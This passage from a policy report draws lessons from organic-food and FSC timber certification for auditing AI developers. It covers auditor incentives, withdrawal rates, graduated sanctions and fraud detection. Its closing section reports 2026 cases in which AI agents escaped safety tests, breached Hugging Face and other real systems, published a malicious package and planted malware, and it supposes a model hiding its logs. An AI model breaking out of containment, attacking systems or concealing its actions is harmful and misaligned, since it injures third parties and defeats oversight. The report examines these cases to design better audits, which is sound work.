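Before accrediting a certifier, USDA checks whether it has the expertise, trained staff and procedures to certify farms. It then audits the certifier's work regularly. If officials find a breach, they must give the certifier written notice and a chance to respond, as happens with farms. USDA can suspend or revoke the accreditation of a certifier that keeps breaking the rules.

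Complaints are another possible source of information, but officials usually refer complaints about a certified farm to that farm's certifier, according to the Congressional Research Service. If a complaint is justified, the certifier may have to conclude that it missed something.

FSC divides supervision of certifiers by region. Its *Public consultation on the general requirements for certification bodies and related procedures* describes ASI as FSC's global assurance provider and as the accreditor for certifiers based outside the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). In the UK and the EEA, national accreditation bodies also take part. When one respondent asked how FSC would ensure that all these bodies applied its rules consistently, FSC replied that they exchange information but that consistency was beyond the scope of the revision.

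ASI can limit a certifier to particular countries or types of certificate, and can narrow that scope without ending the accreditation. This is useful because a supervisor may be more willing to impose a partial sanction than one that closes a business. A government could likewise stop an IVO from assessing biological risks but let it continue its work on cybersecurity. Still, ASI's supervision has not prevented serious failures. The British investigative group Earthsight has linked illegally logged timber to FSC-certified companies.

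The procedure for suspending a certifier is much clearer than how often USDA or ASI uses it. USDA revoked a Wisconsin certifier's accreditation, which shows that it will use its strongest sanction, but one case is too few to estimate how often it does so. The New York figures are a poor guide to that rate because the state had thousands of testers and drivers could easily find another, whereas an American organic certifier has about 600 clients on average, all of whom must find a replacement if it closes.

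Supervision also depends on budgets. Carter reports that limited funding constrained USDA's oversight in the programme's early years and that enforcement increased after a critical audit by the department's inspector general. In April 2025, CCOF's *NOP Employee Support Letter* (2025) urged the government to make any staff cuts in the organic programme "thoughtful and targeted, not broad or indiscriminate", and listed accreditation among the services at stake. CCOF is itself a certifier supervised by the programme, and honest certifiers benefit when a supervisor stops their competitors from cutting corners.

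### An AI auditor with four clients

An AI auditor would depend on each client far more than an organic certifier does. Suppose an auditor has four developers as clients, each paying $5 million a year. It spends $10 million a year on specialist staff and secure computers however many clients it has, plus $1.5 million per client. Its annual profit is $4 million.

If one developer leaves, revenue falls to $15 million and costs fall to $14.5 million. Profit drops by almost 90%, to $500,000. If a second developer leaves, the auditor loses $3 million a year.

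Suppose a certifier has the same revenue and costs, spread equally over 100 clients. Losing one reduces its profit by $140,000, or 3.5%. It can also look for a replacement among thousands of farms. If there are only five frontier developers, the AI auditor's only other potential client is probably already with a competitor.

More auditors would make this dependence worse. The table assumes that five developers pay equal fees and that the auditors have no other income.

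| Number of auditors | Average clients per auditor | Share of an average auditor's revenue from one client |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 40% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 100% |

Each new auditor gives developers another auditor to switch to and leaves the existing auditors with fewer clients, so they depend more on each one. The market-share caps that Hadfield and Clark suggest would also increase this dependence. With a cap of 40%, no auditor could have more than two of the five developers, so losing one could halve its revenue. But government needs several auditors so that it can revoke one auditor's licence without leaving developers unaudited.

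Auditors would have some bargaining power. If only three were qualified and two were fully booked, a developer could not credibly threaten to leave the third. Even if other auditors were available, a developer that switched might miss a legal deadline while the new auditor learned its systems. Rivals and officials would also notice if a developer changed auditors soon after a critical report.

A law could make it harder for developers to exploit a change of auditor. Organic farms must disclose earlier applications to other certifiers. The law could similarly require a developer to give its new auditor the previous auditor's findings, and require both the developer and the previous auditor to tell the government why they parted. The new auditor could then not easily claim ignorance of a known problem. An auditor would also depend less on any one developer if it worked for smaller AI companies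 or in other industries, provided that it kept enough specialists to audit frontier models.

A government could also license several auditors and assign them, as the Gujarat experiment did, instead of letting developers choose. No auditor would then win work by being lenient, and the government could compare their results and replace a bad one. Auditors might still compete if those whose findings held up best in repeat tests received more assignments. An auditor might then exaggerate problems to look diligent, so the government would have to count false alarms as well as missed faults.

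## How often are certificates withdrawn, and what does a low rate show?

In American organic certification, roughly 1.4% to 2.3% of certificate holders lose their certificates in a year. A low rate can mean that a certifier attracts clients by being lenient or that its clients follow the rules.

### The published totals

USDA and its certifiers suspended 595 organic certificates and revoked 14 in fiscal 2019, according to Kloosterman's *Almost 600 organic certifications suspended in FY 2019* (2020). USDA's *Organic Oversight and Enforcement Update* (2019) reports 43,004 certified operations worldwide at about that time. The totals for the next two years come from Food Safety News' *Enforcement stepped up in past year to protect USDA's organic label* and The Packer's *U.S. and Mexico lead list of countries*, and the 2022 totals come from USDA.

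| Period | Lost certification | Certified operations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2019 | 609 | 43,004 | 1.4% |
| 2020 | 679 | 45,578 (start of 2021) | 1.5% |
| 2021 | 626 | 45,578 (start of 2021) | 1.4% |
| 2022 | Nearly 1,000 | 46,372 (start of 2023) | About 2.1% |

A year later, USDA gave a lower count of 43,583 operations for the start of 2023, which would raise the 2022 rate to about 2.3%. In 2022, 452 American operations lost certification, or 1.6% of those in the country, compared with about 2.8% elsewhere.

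USDA left the total out of its report on 2023. *National Organic Program (NOP) Update* (Tucker, 2026) lists more than $845,000 in civil penalties for fiscal 2025 but gives no count of suspensions. Tucker, who runs the programme, called data and enforcement reporting a challenge.

FSC and Fairtrade don't seem to publish a comparable yearly total. The headline figures in FSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) include 1,678 forest management certificates and 68,037 for companies that process or trade wood, but not the number of suspensions. FSC does publish some results from investigations, and reports that certifiers suspended or terminated more than 179 certificate holders that dealt in birch veneer and plywood between 2022 and 2025. That figure can't be turned into a rate without the number of certified birch companies.

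### Paperwork or prohibited practices?

USDA's totals combine farms that never paid their fees with farms that sprayed banned pesticides. The closest available breakdown covers an earlier step, the written notice of non-compliance. *Appraising the administrative burden of USDA organic certification* (Carter, Adams and colleagues, 2022) examined a random sample of 538 notices sent to American operations, mostly in 2015. About 73% cited an administrative failing and 29% cited a breach of the organic standards; some cited both. A third cited the rule on continuing certification from year to year. Only 7.6% concerned substances, such as prohibited pesticides or ingredients.

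The mix among suspensions could be different. Suspensions are most often proposed because a farm has not corrected or successfully rebutted a notice, according to a USDA enforcement instruction (2015), so a farm can lose its certificate over an unpaid fee. But missing paperwork is usually easier to fix than a contaminated field, which would make the cases that reach suspension more serious on average.

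Revocations are a better guide to deliberate violations, because USDA tells certifiers to propose revocation only when they have evidence of intent. The 14 revocations in fiscal 2019 were about 2% of all losses of certification, or one for every 3,000 certified operations. Revocations do not measure how common fraud is, because a certifier may suspect fraud without being able to prove it, and an operation may settle or leave before its certification is revoked.

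Most notices do not end in the loss of a certificate. Judging by records that Carter and colleagues obtained, certifiers sent about 4,600 notices in 2015, or 17 for every 100 American operations. If they sent as many in both 2021 and 2022, when 273 and 452 American operations lost certification, there was one loss for every 17 notices in 2021 and one for every 10 in 2022. This estimate is rough because the records may be incomplete and one farm can receive several notices.

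Fairtrade auditors also find far more failures than could plausibly end in suspension. In the year covered by FLOCERT's *Our Year in Numbers*, they carried out 3,409 audits and recorded 20,194 non-conformities, an average of 5.9 per audit. At least four in five audited organisations had one or more. FLOCERT doesn't give the number of suspensions there, but even if it had suspended 5% of its 5,996 customers, that would be only one suspension for every 67 non-conformities, so the great majority presumably end in correction.

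### Why a low rate is ambiguous

The share of holders that lose their certificates for serious breaches is

w = b × d × s

where b is the share of holders in serious breach, d is the share of those breaches that audits catch, and s is the share of caught holders that lose their certificates. Very different schemes can produce the same w.

| | In serious breach (b) | Caught (d) | Caught holders that lose the certificate (s) | Withdrawal rate (w) |
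|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest holders | 1.5% | 100% | 100% | 1.5% |
| Weak audits | 10% | 15% | 100% | 1.5% |
| Lenient certifiers | 30% | 50% | 10% | 1.5% |

If holders are honest and audits are perfect, nobody in serious breach keeps a certificate. If audits are weak, 8.6% of the remaining holders are still in serious breach. If certifiers are lenient, about 15% have undetected breaches, even assuming that every holder who was caught but kept a certificate has since complied.

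A change in the rate is also ambiguous. Around 2017, Organic Produce Network's *Organic farms from top 2 organic states lose certification* reported nearly 1,000 suspensions and revocations over five years. USDA later counted about as many in 2022 alone. Organic farms may have become less honest, but enforcement had also grown. USDA's *Compliance and Enforcement Updates* attributes a 2019 increase in closed investigations and other cases to extra staff and new investigative tools.

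Closer scrutiny has had very different results in different sectors, and the overall withdrawal rate does not show these differences. After 2016, USDA investigated organic grain from the Black Sea region, where it found farms reporting yields far above regional averages. By 2019, at least 180 operations there, about 60% of the total, had lost or surrendered their certification. At the ordinary rate of 1.4% a year, only about 13 of some 300 operations would have lost it in three years. In 2018, USDA also sent federal auditors on unannounced visits to American dairies chosen partly by size and past compliance. All the dairies they visited met the minimum grazing requirements, although some had other faults to correct.

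The withdrawal rate also depends on how well certifiers enforce the rules. In 2014, USDA reviewed almost half of certifiers and cited 62% of those for failing to enforce the rules correctly, according to Food Safety News' *USDA audit of organic certifying agents suggests program may need overhaul* (2014). In 2019, USDA called certifiers "highly competent" because they met 94% of its criteria. Both figures could describe the same quality of work, since a certifier with a 94% chance of meeting each of 16 unrelated criteria would have a 63% chance of failing at least one.

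Some holders also leave before anyone can withdraw their certificates. FSC's *Results of the Eurasia birch wood panel investigation* reports that some companies ended their own certificates after the investigation began, possibly to avoid handing over transaction data. In organic farming, 2,825 operations voluntarily surrendered their certification between 2024 and 2025, according to the National Organic Coalition's *Why Are We Losing Organic Farms?*. Most of them probably had ordinary reasons. Data from three certifiers showed that 40% to 50% of departing farmers had stopped farming organically but stayed in agriculture, and 30% had gone out of business. But if even a tenth of the 2,825 left to avoid a sanction, the official count of withdrawn certificates would leave out about 280 failures.

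### How to measure what audits miss

Random re-audits are the most direct way to tell whether a low withdrawal rate reflects weak audits or honest holders. Suppose an independent team re-audited 50 randomly chosen holders under the weak-audit scheme in the table. It would have a 99% chance of finding at least one serious breach if it detected every breach among those holders, and an 89% chance if it detected only half. The Gujarat back-checks applied much the same method to pollution readings.

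Product tests do not depend on the producer's records, but they detect only some breaches. A laboratory can find a pesticide in soybeans but can't tell whether a cow spent enough days on pasture. Clean results from a small sample are also weak evidence of compliance. In 2023, USDA tested a dozen containers of imported organic soybean meal and found no prohibited residues or genetically modified material. Even if a tenth of all containers had been contaminated, there would have been a 28% chance that 12 chosen at random were all clean.

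A supervisor could also plant known violations and count how many the auditors notice. With a farm's agreement, it might add an invoice for a banned pesticide to the accounts, or make recorded sales exceed what the fields could produce. If auditors found three of 20 planted violations, the best estimate of d would be 15%, but with so few trials the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. If every holder caught lost its certificate, a 1.5% withdrawal rate would then be consistent with 4% to 47% of holders being in serious breach. Real cheats may also hide their breaches better than the supervisor does.

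Violations discovered by outsiders provide another estimate of the share of violators that auditors catch. If journalists or researchers identified 40 serious violators without using audit reports, and auditors had already caught six of them, that would suggest a detection rate of 15%. But outsiders tend to investigate where they suspect fraud, so the cases they find may be easier or harder for auditors to detect than typical ones.

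### Correction before punishment

Organic certifiers use graduated sanctions, which become heavier as a breach becomes more serious or persists. USDA's 2015 instruction sets out four levels:

- **Minor issue:** the farm can fix the fault without a formal plan and keeps its certificate, usually after receiving a letter.
- **Notice of non-compliance:** the fault needs a corrective plan, and the certifier checks that the farm carries it out.
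- **Proposed suspension:** the farm has failed to correct an earlier breach, its whole organic plan has broken down, or it has accidentally put a prohibited substance on its land.
- **Proposed revocation:** the farm has broken the rules deliberately or falsified its records.

USDA had tried a more detailed scheme in 2012, which listed sanctions for breaking individual rules. It concluded from certifiers' reactions that the list was too complex and focused too much on record-keeping. The 2015 version leaves more to the certifier's judgement.

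A sanction can also apply to part of a business. If a farmer accidentally sprays one field, the certifier can suspend that field for three years and leave the rest certified. USDA's *Oversight and Enforcement Update* (2026) describes a Mexican raspberry grower whose poorly cleaned equipment had contaminated its organic fields. The grower surrendered certification for those fields and accepted an extra inspection every year. USDA's *Settlement Agreements 2025* describes a Minnesota farm that gave up only its livestock certification.

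Mild sanctions encourage honest reporting. If every recorded fault could end a client's business, an auditor would be reluctant to record any, and the client would hide faults that it might otherwise admit and repair. Mild sanctions also let a certifier keep inspecting a farm while it corrects a problem, which the certifier can't do once it has expelled the farm.

### When correction has no end

Requiring a company only to correct a breach may not deter it from breaking the rules. Suppose a breach saves a farm $10,000 a year and each yearly audit has a 25% chance of catching it. The farm can expect to save $40,000 before it is caught. If it then only has to start complying, it keeps the money and is better off than a neighbour who complied throughout. A fine of more than $40,000 would remove the average gain, as would a credible threat of losing a certificate worth more than that.

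Organic appeals give some support to this concern. USDA closed 83 appeals in 2023, of which 49 ended in settlements, 14 in decisions upholding the proposed sanction and 20 in dismissals. It also received 27 reports that operations had breached settlements. Fourteen of those operations came into compliance and one received a further settlement. USDA confirmed continuing violations in seven cases, and the other five were still open.

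A USDA enforcement document shows how long this can last. After one operation breached its settlement by missing a fee payment, USDA sent it a notice of non-compliance in January 2024. It sent two more in May about the operation's yearly renewal, fees and records. Each time, USDA asked the operation to correct the problem. Giving repeated chances may be reasonable for an unpaid fee, but an operation that cheats deliberately could exploit them.

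The remedy is to make the consequences more severe with each violation. Tucker describes an organic operation that had surrendered its certificate but kept selling products as organic. It paid a civil penalty and re-entered the programme under a settlement that allows faster enforcement if it breaks the rules again. Under organic rules, a suspended operation must also prove that it has corrected every breach before it returns, according to eCFR.

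### Developers too important to decertify

Suppose a law required government agencies to buy AI only from certified developers, and a company that supplied tax offices, hospitals and banks failed its renewal audit. If the company lost its certificate, the agencies would have to replace its models, and cautious private customers might do the same, even though the models would still work. The certifier would face pressure to renew from the company and everyone who relied on it, including the government that licensed the certifier.

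Forestry and organic farming show that important suppliers can lose certification. *Major Canadian Timber Company Loses FSC Certification* (Melton, 2014) reports that certificates for three forests managed by the timber company Resolute were under suspension in 2014, even though termination might have affected American supplies of certified paper and lumber. Four other Resolute sites kept their certificates. USDA's action in the Black Sea region affected a larger share of the market. The region's share of the value of key organic imports fell from 49% in 2016 to 21% in 2018.

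Buyers in both markets could go elsewhere, but an AI developer's customers may have only a few alternatives, and those competitors might lack the computing capacity to serve everyone who wanted to switch. A hospital would also have to test a replacement before trusting it with patients. If withdrawal would cost customers $5 billion and officials expected it to prevent $1 billion of harm, the developer could reasonably doubt that they would allow it. The developer could make officials more reluctant by signing long contracts with public agencies.

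A transition period would make the threat of withdrawal more believable. When an organic certifier leaves the programme, its clients have 60 days to apply to another and stay certified in the meantime, according to USDA's *Oversight Update*. An AI scheme could let existing customers keep using a model for six months while barring new contracts. If the model itself were dangerous, this would not be safe, and the government would need emergency powers over its use.

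The withdrawal rate would be even less informative for AI developers than for farms. With five certified developers and a 1.5% yearly rate, the scheme would withdraw one certificate about every 13 years on average, and would have a 47% chance of withdrawing none in ten years. Ten years without a withdrawal could mean that the developers were safe, the auditors were weak, officials were afraid to act, or the number of developers was small. To judge the scheme, outsiders would need to know what the auditors found, how long each correction took and which faults came back.

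### Narrower sanctions

Sanctions that leave existing customers with a working product are easier to impose.

| Sanction | What the developer loses | Who else bears the cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full withdrawal | Every benefit of certification | Customers that require a certified supplier | Officials may never use it |
| Hold on new releases | Time and sales to competitors | Customers waiting for the new model | Does nothing about models already in use |
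| Shorter certificate | Money and staff time for more audits | Few others | A mild punishment |
| Fine | Money | Few others, unless prices rise | The developer may treat it as a business expense |
| Loss of legal protection | Its defence in lawsuits | Insurers and investors | Matters only if someone may sue |

A hold on new releases would probably worry a frontier developer most, since a few months' delay could let a competitor take its customers. It also disrupts the public less than withdrawal, because existing services continue. The rule would need to allow security fixes but stop the developer from passing off a new model as one. The hold would also have to cover internal use, or the developer could keep using the delayed model for its own research.

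Shorter certificates are more useful for finding problems than for punishing them. If each audit has a 15% chance of catching a breach, replacing one audit every three years with six half-yearly audits raises the chance of catching it from 15% to 62%. This assumes the audits are independent. If the same auditor repeats the same tests, it may miss the same breach every time.

Fines must be large enough to affect a company's decisions. A developer with $5 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million in less than two hours, so a single fine of that size, as in the Illinois law, would hardly matter. A fine based on revenue, or one that grew each day until the developer corrected the breach, would be harder to ignore.

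When a developer loses legal protection, its product stays available, but injured people can sue again. A certifier could limit the loss to the risk in question, so a developer that neglected its defences against cyberattacks could lose protection from lawsuits over hacking but keep it for other harms. Losing protection would be a weak threat for harms that are hard to trace to one model or too large for the company to pay for.

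A law could make these sanctions more credible by setting them in advance. For example, a developer that missed a deadline for correction could face a daily fine, and a second missed deadline could automatically stop new releases. The certifier would then not have to decide, under pressure from its client, whether to impose a sanction. But exceptions could make the sanctions less credible again. In the organic programme, the Secretary of Agriculture can shorten or cancel the five-year ban after a revocation if that is in the programme's best interest. If an AI law had such a clause, the developer with the most customers would have the strongest case for an exemption.

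## Who uncovered the violations that certifiers missed?

Journalists, campaigners, customers, workers and government inspectors exposed many of the best-known violations in organic food and certified timber. These cases show what kinds of evidence revealed cheating that routine audits had not stopped. They don't prove that certifiers miss most violations, because faults that auditors find and producers correct rarely make the news.

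### Ordinary grain sold as organic

Randy Constant, a Missouri grain dealer, led what prosecutors called the largest organic fraud in American history. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Iowa reports in *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison* that he sold more than 11.5 million bushels of grain between 2010 and 2017, over 90% of it falsely marketed as organic. In 2016, his sales equalled about 7% of comparable organic corn and 8% of organic soybeans grown in the United States.

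Constant had certified organic fields in Nebraska and Missouri, and told customers that his grain came from them. *Owner of Northeast Iowa Organic Grain Brokerage Pleads Guilty to Fraudulent Sales*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Iowa, describes three deceptions. He bought grain from other growers, sold crops from certified fields that had received unauthorised sprays, and mixed organic grain with conventional grain. Modern Farmer's *The Inside Story of One of the Biggest Organic Farm Scams* (2020) explains that inspectors could visit a small, genuine organic farm, whose crop Constant then mixed with far more conventional grain. An inspector's report could therefore be accurate about the farm but not cover most of the grain he sold.

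The first public warning came from a customer's laboratory test. Roseboro (2021), in *New Yorker magazine article cites The Organic & Non-GMO Report*, reports that a Nevada soybean processor received a railcar of supposedly organic soybeans in 2007, and one sample tested 20% genetically modified. Constant had signed the shipping document. Nevada's organic certifier opened an inquiry that produced no result, and Roseboro says USDA took no action.

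The laboratory acknowledged at the time that one bad railcar could have been an accident, but the fraud Constant later admitted went on until 2017. USDA's inspector general and the FBI investigated it, and in 2019 a judge sentenced Constant to 122 months in prison. Three farmers who supplied him received between three and 24 months.

### Comparing sales with what the land could grow

A certifier can look for this kind of fraud through volume reconciliation, also called a mass balance. The inspector works out the most that a farm could have sold as organic and compares it with what the farm did sell:

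certified sales ≤ opening stock + harvest + certified purchases − losses − closing stock

Suppose a farm has 1,000 certified acres that yield 100 bushels each. It starts the year with 10,000 bushels in store, loses 5,000 to spoilage and ends with none. It could have sold at most 105,000 bushels of its own grain, so if its sales invoices add up to 160,000, at least 55,000 came from somewhere else.

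Constant sold roughly 1.6 million bushels a year on average. At 100 bushels an acre, growing that much would take about 16,000 acres, and more for soybeans, which yield less than corn. A certifier with his full sales figures could have asked where that land was. But a dishonest seller can show the inspector only some of his invoices, so the certifier also needs figures from buyers.

When USDA audited the certifier ASCO, it reviewed inspection reports on three operations and found that inspectors were not consistently tracing products through the records. ASCO responded in March 2022 with new templates for comparing volumes and yields.

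Even a careful reconciliation leaves room for fraud. If the farm in the example harvested only 80 bushels an acre but the inspector accepted 100 as plausible, it could buy 20,000 bushels of ordinary grain, sell them as its own and still balance its books. The method also misses forbidden practices that don't reduce the harvest. Constant's sprayed fields would have passed, and so would the grain of Mark Haines, an Iowa man who used prohibited treated seed and concealed it from a state-run certifier. He received 33 months in prison, according to *Sigourney Man Sentenced to Mail Fraud and Defrauding the IRS*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Iowa.

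### Inflated volumes of plywood

FSC's "transaction verification" is a version of volume reconciliation that covers a whole supply chain. All companies that trade a particular product must submit their purchases and sales for the same period, and investigators compare the two sides of each deal. If a company invents a purchase of certified wood to make its own books balance, its supposed supplier will have no matching sale.

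In July 2019, FSC and ASI, which supervises FSC's certifiers, began such a check on plywood made in China, where FSC saw a risk of false claims. Companies that traded plywood surfaced with calophyllum, a tropical wood, had to submit their records for the first half of that year. FSC and ASI found that the Jiangsu High Hope Arser group and its manufacturers had inflated their volumes of certified wood and sold the excess in Europe as FSC-certified. FSC reported that four certificates had been terminated and two suspended, and that products traced to specific false claims were losing their certified status.

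The companies were still in the FSC system when the investigation began, so their ordinary audits had not stopped the fraud. FSC and its accreditor found it by collecting data that no single certifier would normally hold. Earthsight, a British investigative group, objects that FSC does not intend to make these checks standard. If FSC checks only where it already suspects wrongdoing, fraud in supply chains that look safe could continue.

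### Disputed timber from Ukraine

In 2020, FSC cited the termination of certificates held by 29 Ukrainian organisations as evidence that it acts against fraud. According to Earthsight's *Flatpacked Forests FAQ* (2020), however, journalists and campaigners exposed the fraud before FSC detected it. Polyprom, Ukraine's leading charcoal exporter, had passed off uncertified wood as certified. All 29 organisations were its subsidiaries or suppliers, and they shared 16 certificates.

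FSC also pointed to investigations by ASI, some with unannounced visits, that led FSC to suspend or terminate the licences attached to 18 other Ukrainian certificates. Earthsight replied that outsiders had uncovered those cases too. FSC did act once it had evidence, and it introduced a public "terminated and blocked" status for companies caught deliberately making false claims.

Another dispute was over whether logging done openly was legal. Ukrainian law restricts "sanitary felling", the removal of damaged or diseased trees, during the animals' breeding season from April to mid-June. The State Environmental Inspectorate considered some felling at Velyky Bychkiv illegal. FSC's certifiers and ASI saw no violation because they held that the ban applied only in areas designated by local authorities. But FSC had earlier told Earthsight that the ban covered all areas.

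Surprise visits would not have changed this outcome, because the certifier and the inspectorate disagreed about the law. An unclear rule lets a certifier choose the reading that suits its client, whether or not that is its motive. FSC sensibly asked the Ukrainian authorities to interpret the law, but only after Earthsight's report.

### A Brazilian logger with four suspensions

Samise, one of Brazil's biggest logging companies, held an FSC certificate for a decade while working in a national forest in the Amazon. Earthsight's *Watch your step! The Dutch decking built with suspect Amazon timber* reconstructs the case from satellite images, court files and official documents. In May 2023, inspectors from ICMBio, the federal agency that manages protected areas, found logs with Samise's tags on a neighbouring farm and evidence of tag tampering at the company's river port. The agency banned all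 of Samise's activities.

A court lifted the ban in July, partly because a DNA test suggested the logs on the farm were not Samise's. Earthsight found that Samise's co-owner also co-owned the parent company of the laboratory that ran the test. About a week after the ruling, ICMBio caught employees sanding identification numbers off logs and replacing them. The inspectors suspected tampering with more than 600 logs, and the Brazilian Forest Service suspended the concession on July 31. Samise denies tampering and says weather wore the markings away. In September 2025, a court convicted the company in one of two criminal cases.

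The certifier Imaflora suspended Samise's FSC certificate four times between August 2023 and December 2025, twice in response to government suspensions of the concession. The other two suspensions followed unresolved labour problems and faults in the mapping of conservation areas, so Imaflora's own oversight found some violations. Imaflora cancelled the certificate on March 24, 2026, the day Earthsight sent it the findings, but called the timing a coincidence. In June, the Forest Service permanently ended the concession, as Mongabay's *Dutch importers linked to suspect Amazon timber, investigation finds* (2026) reported.

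Imaflora did nothing during the first government ban, which lasted 39 days. In its *Company Response* (2026), Imaflora explains that Samise had not told it about the ban and that it learned of the problems only in August. Between yearly audits, it relies on reports, official notifications and the press. FSC's *Company Response* (2026) confirms that no specific rule required Samise to report a government suspension. FSC later told Mongabay that certificate holders must report changes to their operations within ten days, but admitted that its rules don't specify whether this includes government sanctions.

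Better reporting and record checks could have closed this gap without anyone monitoring the logging on site. A rule requiring Samise to report any government sanction would have helped, but a company that hides violations might ignore it. Imaflora could also have checked the agencies' records every month. The equivalent for AI would be a rule that developers tell their auditor about every safety investigation and serious incident within days, with the regulator also notifying the auditor directly.

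Suspending a certificate didn't keep Samise's timber out of the market either. Earthsight found that Dutch importers received more than 1,000 cubic metres of it during the first suspension, and shipment records marked some of the wood as FSC. Samise says it told its customers about each suspension. FSC expects buyers to check a supplier's status in its public database, so the sanction depends partly on companies that would lose supplies by enforcing it.

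### More than 340 accused companies

The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists reported in 2023 that more than 340 certified forest-industry companies worldwide had been accused of environmental crimes or other wrongdoing since 1998. About 50 of them held certificates when a government agency fined or convicted them. The accusers in the other cases included campaigners and local communities, and not every accusation is proven.

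GIJN's *How a Global Team Used Data to Interrogate Green Claims* describes how the reporters matched companies to certificates. They gathered nearly 2,000 case studies on 410 companies from court files, government databases, freedom of information requests and campaigners' reports. They then searched for each company in the databases of FSC, its rival PEFC and other schemes, and noted who had audited it and when. Their final analysis included only cases that occurred while a certificate was valid, so they didn't blame a certifier for a company's conduct before it took on the company or after it withdrew the certificate.

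Even so, the count does not give a failure rate. Dividing 340 by the almost 70,000 certificates of FSC alone gives about 0.5%, but the accusations cover 25 years and several schemes, while the certificates come from one scheme in one year. A proper rate would divide the number of violations by the total number of years that all certified companies held certificates. ICIJ also believes it missed many cases, because government databases often leave out offenders' names.

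To judge whether certification reduces violations, researchers would also need a comparison group of similar uncertified companies that are watched just as closely. Campaigners might pay more attention to famous certified companies, which would make those companies look worse. Certifiers might also avoid the most lawless regions, which would make certified companies look better.

The auditing firms told ICIJ that they miss violations in a small percentage of the cases they audit. Linda Brown, co-founder of the certifier SCS Global Services, accused critics of treating exceptions as the rule. We can't tell from ICIJ's figures who is right, but some of its examples are hard to excuse. In Finland, auditors' reports on two forestry companies did not mention that courts had fined the companies for felling trees in protected areas, although an auditor could have found those fines without leaving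 the office.

### What complaints add

Auditors learn where to look from complaints. FLOCERT's *Annual Complaints Statistics 2025* (2026) records 191 allegations that Fairtrade organisations had broken the standards or their contracts. Workers made 54 of them, members of the accused organisations 41, customers in the supply chain 29, and the media only two. Almost half therefore came from workers and members, who could see the organisation on days when no auditor was there.

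FLOCERT accepted 126 allegations and closed 88 during the year. It found 68 of those 88 (77%) at least partly substantiated, including 46 fully substantiated. That percentage can't be applied to all 191 allegations, because FLOCERT rejected some, accusers withdrew others and 38 investigations were still open. Among the allegations investigated in 2024, 50 out of 87 (57%) were at least partly substantiated, according to FLOCERT's *Complaints Management Statistics 2024* (2025).

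To investigate the 88 allegations, FLOCERT used 31 unannounced audits, two of them remote, and 33 focused audits, which concentrate on particular issues. It examined another 22 as part of an initial or renewal audit and settled two from documents and earlier results. When a worker's complaint prompts an unannounced audit, the auditor knows which records or fields to check first, which is an advantage over a random audit. The average case still took 4.9 months. The statistics also don't separate faults that earlier audits had missed from those that arose later, so they can't show how often auditors miss violations.

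USDA received 755 complaints about organic products in 2025, according to the National Organic Program's newsletter, *Organic Insider*. Many were about businesses that used the word "organic" without a certificate, so the total is a poor measure of how many violations certifiers missed. Some accused certified producers of violations, such as selling more than their farm could grow.

Complaints can also start with a buyer's test. A large American berry brand received raspberries that tested positive for a prohibited substance, and California's organic programme then complained to USDA about the Mexican trader that sold them. The investigation led to the Mexican grower that surrendered certification for its contaminated fields. The National Organic Program reports that the affected lots could not be sold as organic and that 191 cartons were destroyed.

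USDA also looks for violations in trade data. Since March 2024, every organic shipment to the United States has needed an electronic import certificate that records its origin, product and quantity. Irregularities in these data led officials to two companies that had imported products from China without the required certificates. One could not show that its plant extracts and juices were organic, and the inquiry ended with its supplier's suspension. The other had to re-export frozen vegetables.

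Officials sampled pea protein at the Port of Long Beach because they considered it high-risk. One shipment had no valid import certificate, and another contained a prohibited substance. The officials turned away more than 21 tons and suspended the exporter's certification. A yearly factory visit might have missed both problems, since each could arise in a single shipment.

### AI agents that left their tests

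Several AI systems broke into real computers during safety tests in 2026. None of the known cases came to light through a yearly audit.

In July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, detected an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible and had been looking for the solution to a cybersecurity test. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that OpenAI's security team had noticed unusual activity by the models, while Hugging Face's team detected and stopped the attack on Hugging Face's systems.

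That disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine its past tests, according to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). Anthropic found that Claude models had accessed three organisations' systems. One model reached a production database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. The company reviewed more than 141,000 records, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The cause was a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet.

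The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic later widened its search to 481 million transcripts and identified four cases, all in tests built by the same partner. In early August, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI disclosed more escapes on a single day. Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, reports that one agent had faked identities to plant malware and another had broken into a real website.

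A yearly audit would have been too slow to stop the attack on Hugging Face. An audit before the test might have found the weakness that let the models out, if the auditor had tried to break out of the test environment. An audit afterwards could check whether OpenAI had fixed the cause and disclosed everything it knew.

The Anthropic cases are a better argument for audits, because the company didn't notice them until it went looking. But an auditor who read a small sample of records would probably have missed them too. If ten of 141,000 test records showed a break-in, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 7% chance of including one. The auditor would have needed to order a search of all the records, or to check whether each supposedly isolated test could reach the internet. An audit limited to the developer's own systems might also have missed the partner's test environment.

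Searching old records works only if they are complete. Anthropic concluded that in these cases Claude had never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. A model that deleted or altered its logs could hide violations from the same search, so developers should keep copies that the model cannot reach.

### Reports from inside and outside a developer

Neighbours, pickers and buyers may notice a violation at a coffee cooperative, but most of what happens inside an AI developer is visible only to its staff and a few contractors. Protecting whistleblowers therefore matters even more at AI developers. Laws like the one in Illinois should also cover staff at testing partners, because Anthropic's incidents began there.

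Whistleblowers are harder to keep anonymous when few people know about a violation. If only six engineers knew that a company had skipped a safety test, managers could quickly guess who reported it. An auditor could make the source less obvious by investigating the complaint during a wider inspection, as FLOCERT sometimes does when it adds an allegation to a renewal audit. Waiting for the next scheduled audit would be unwise if the danger were urgent.

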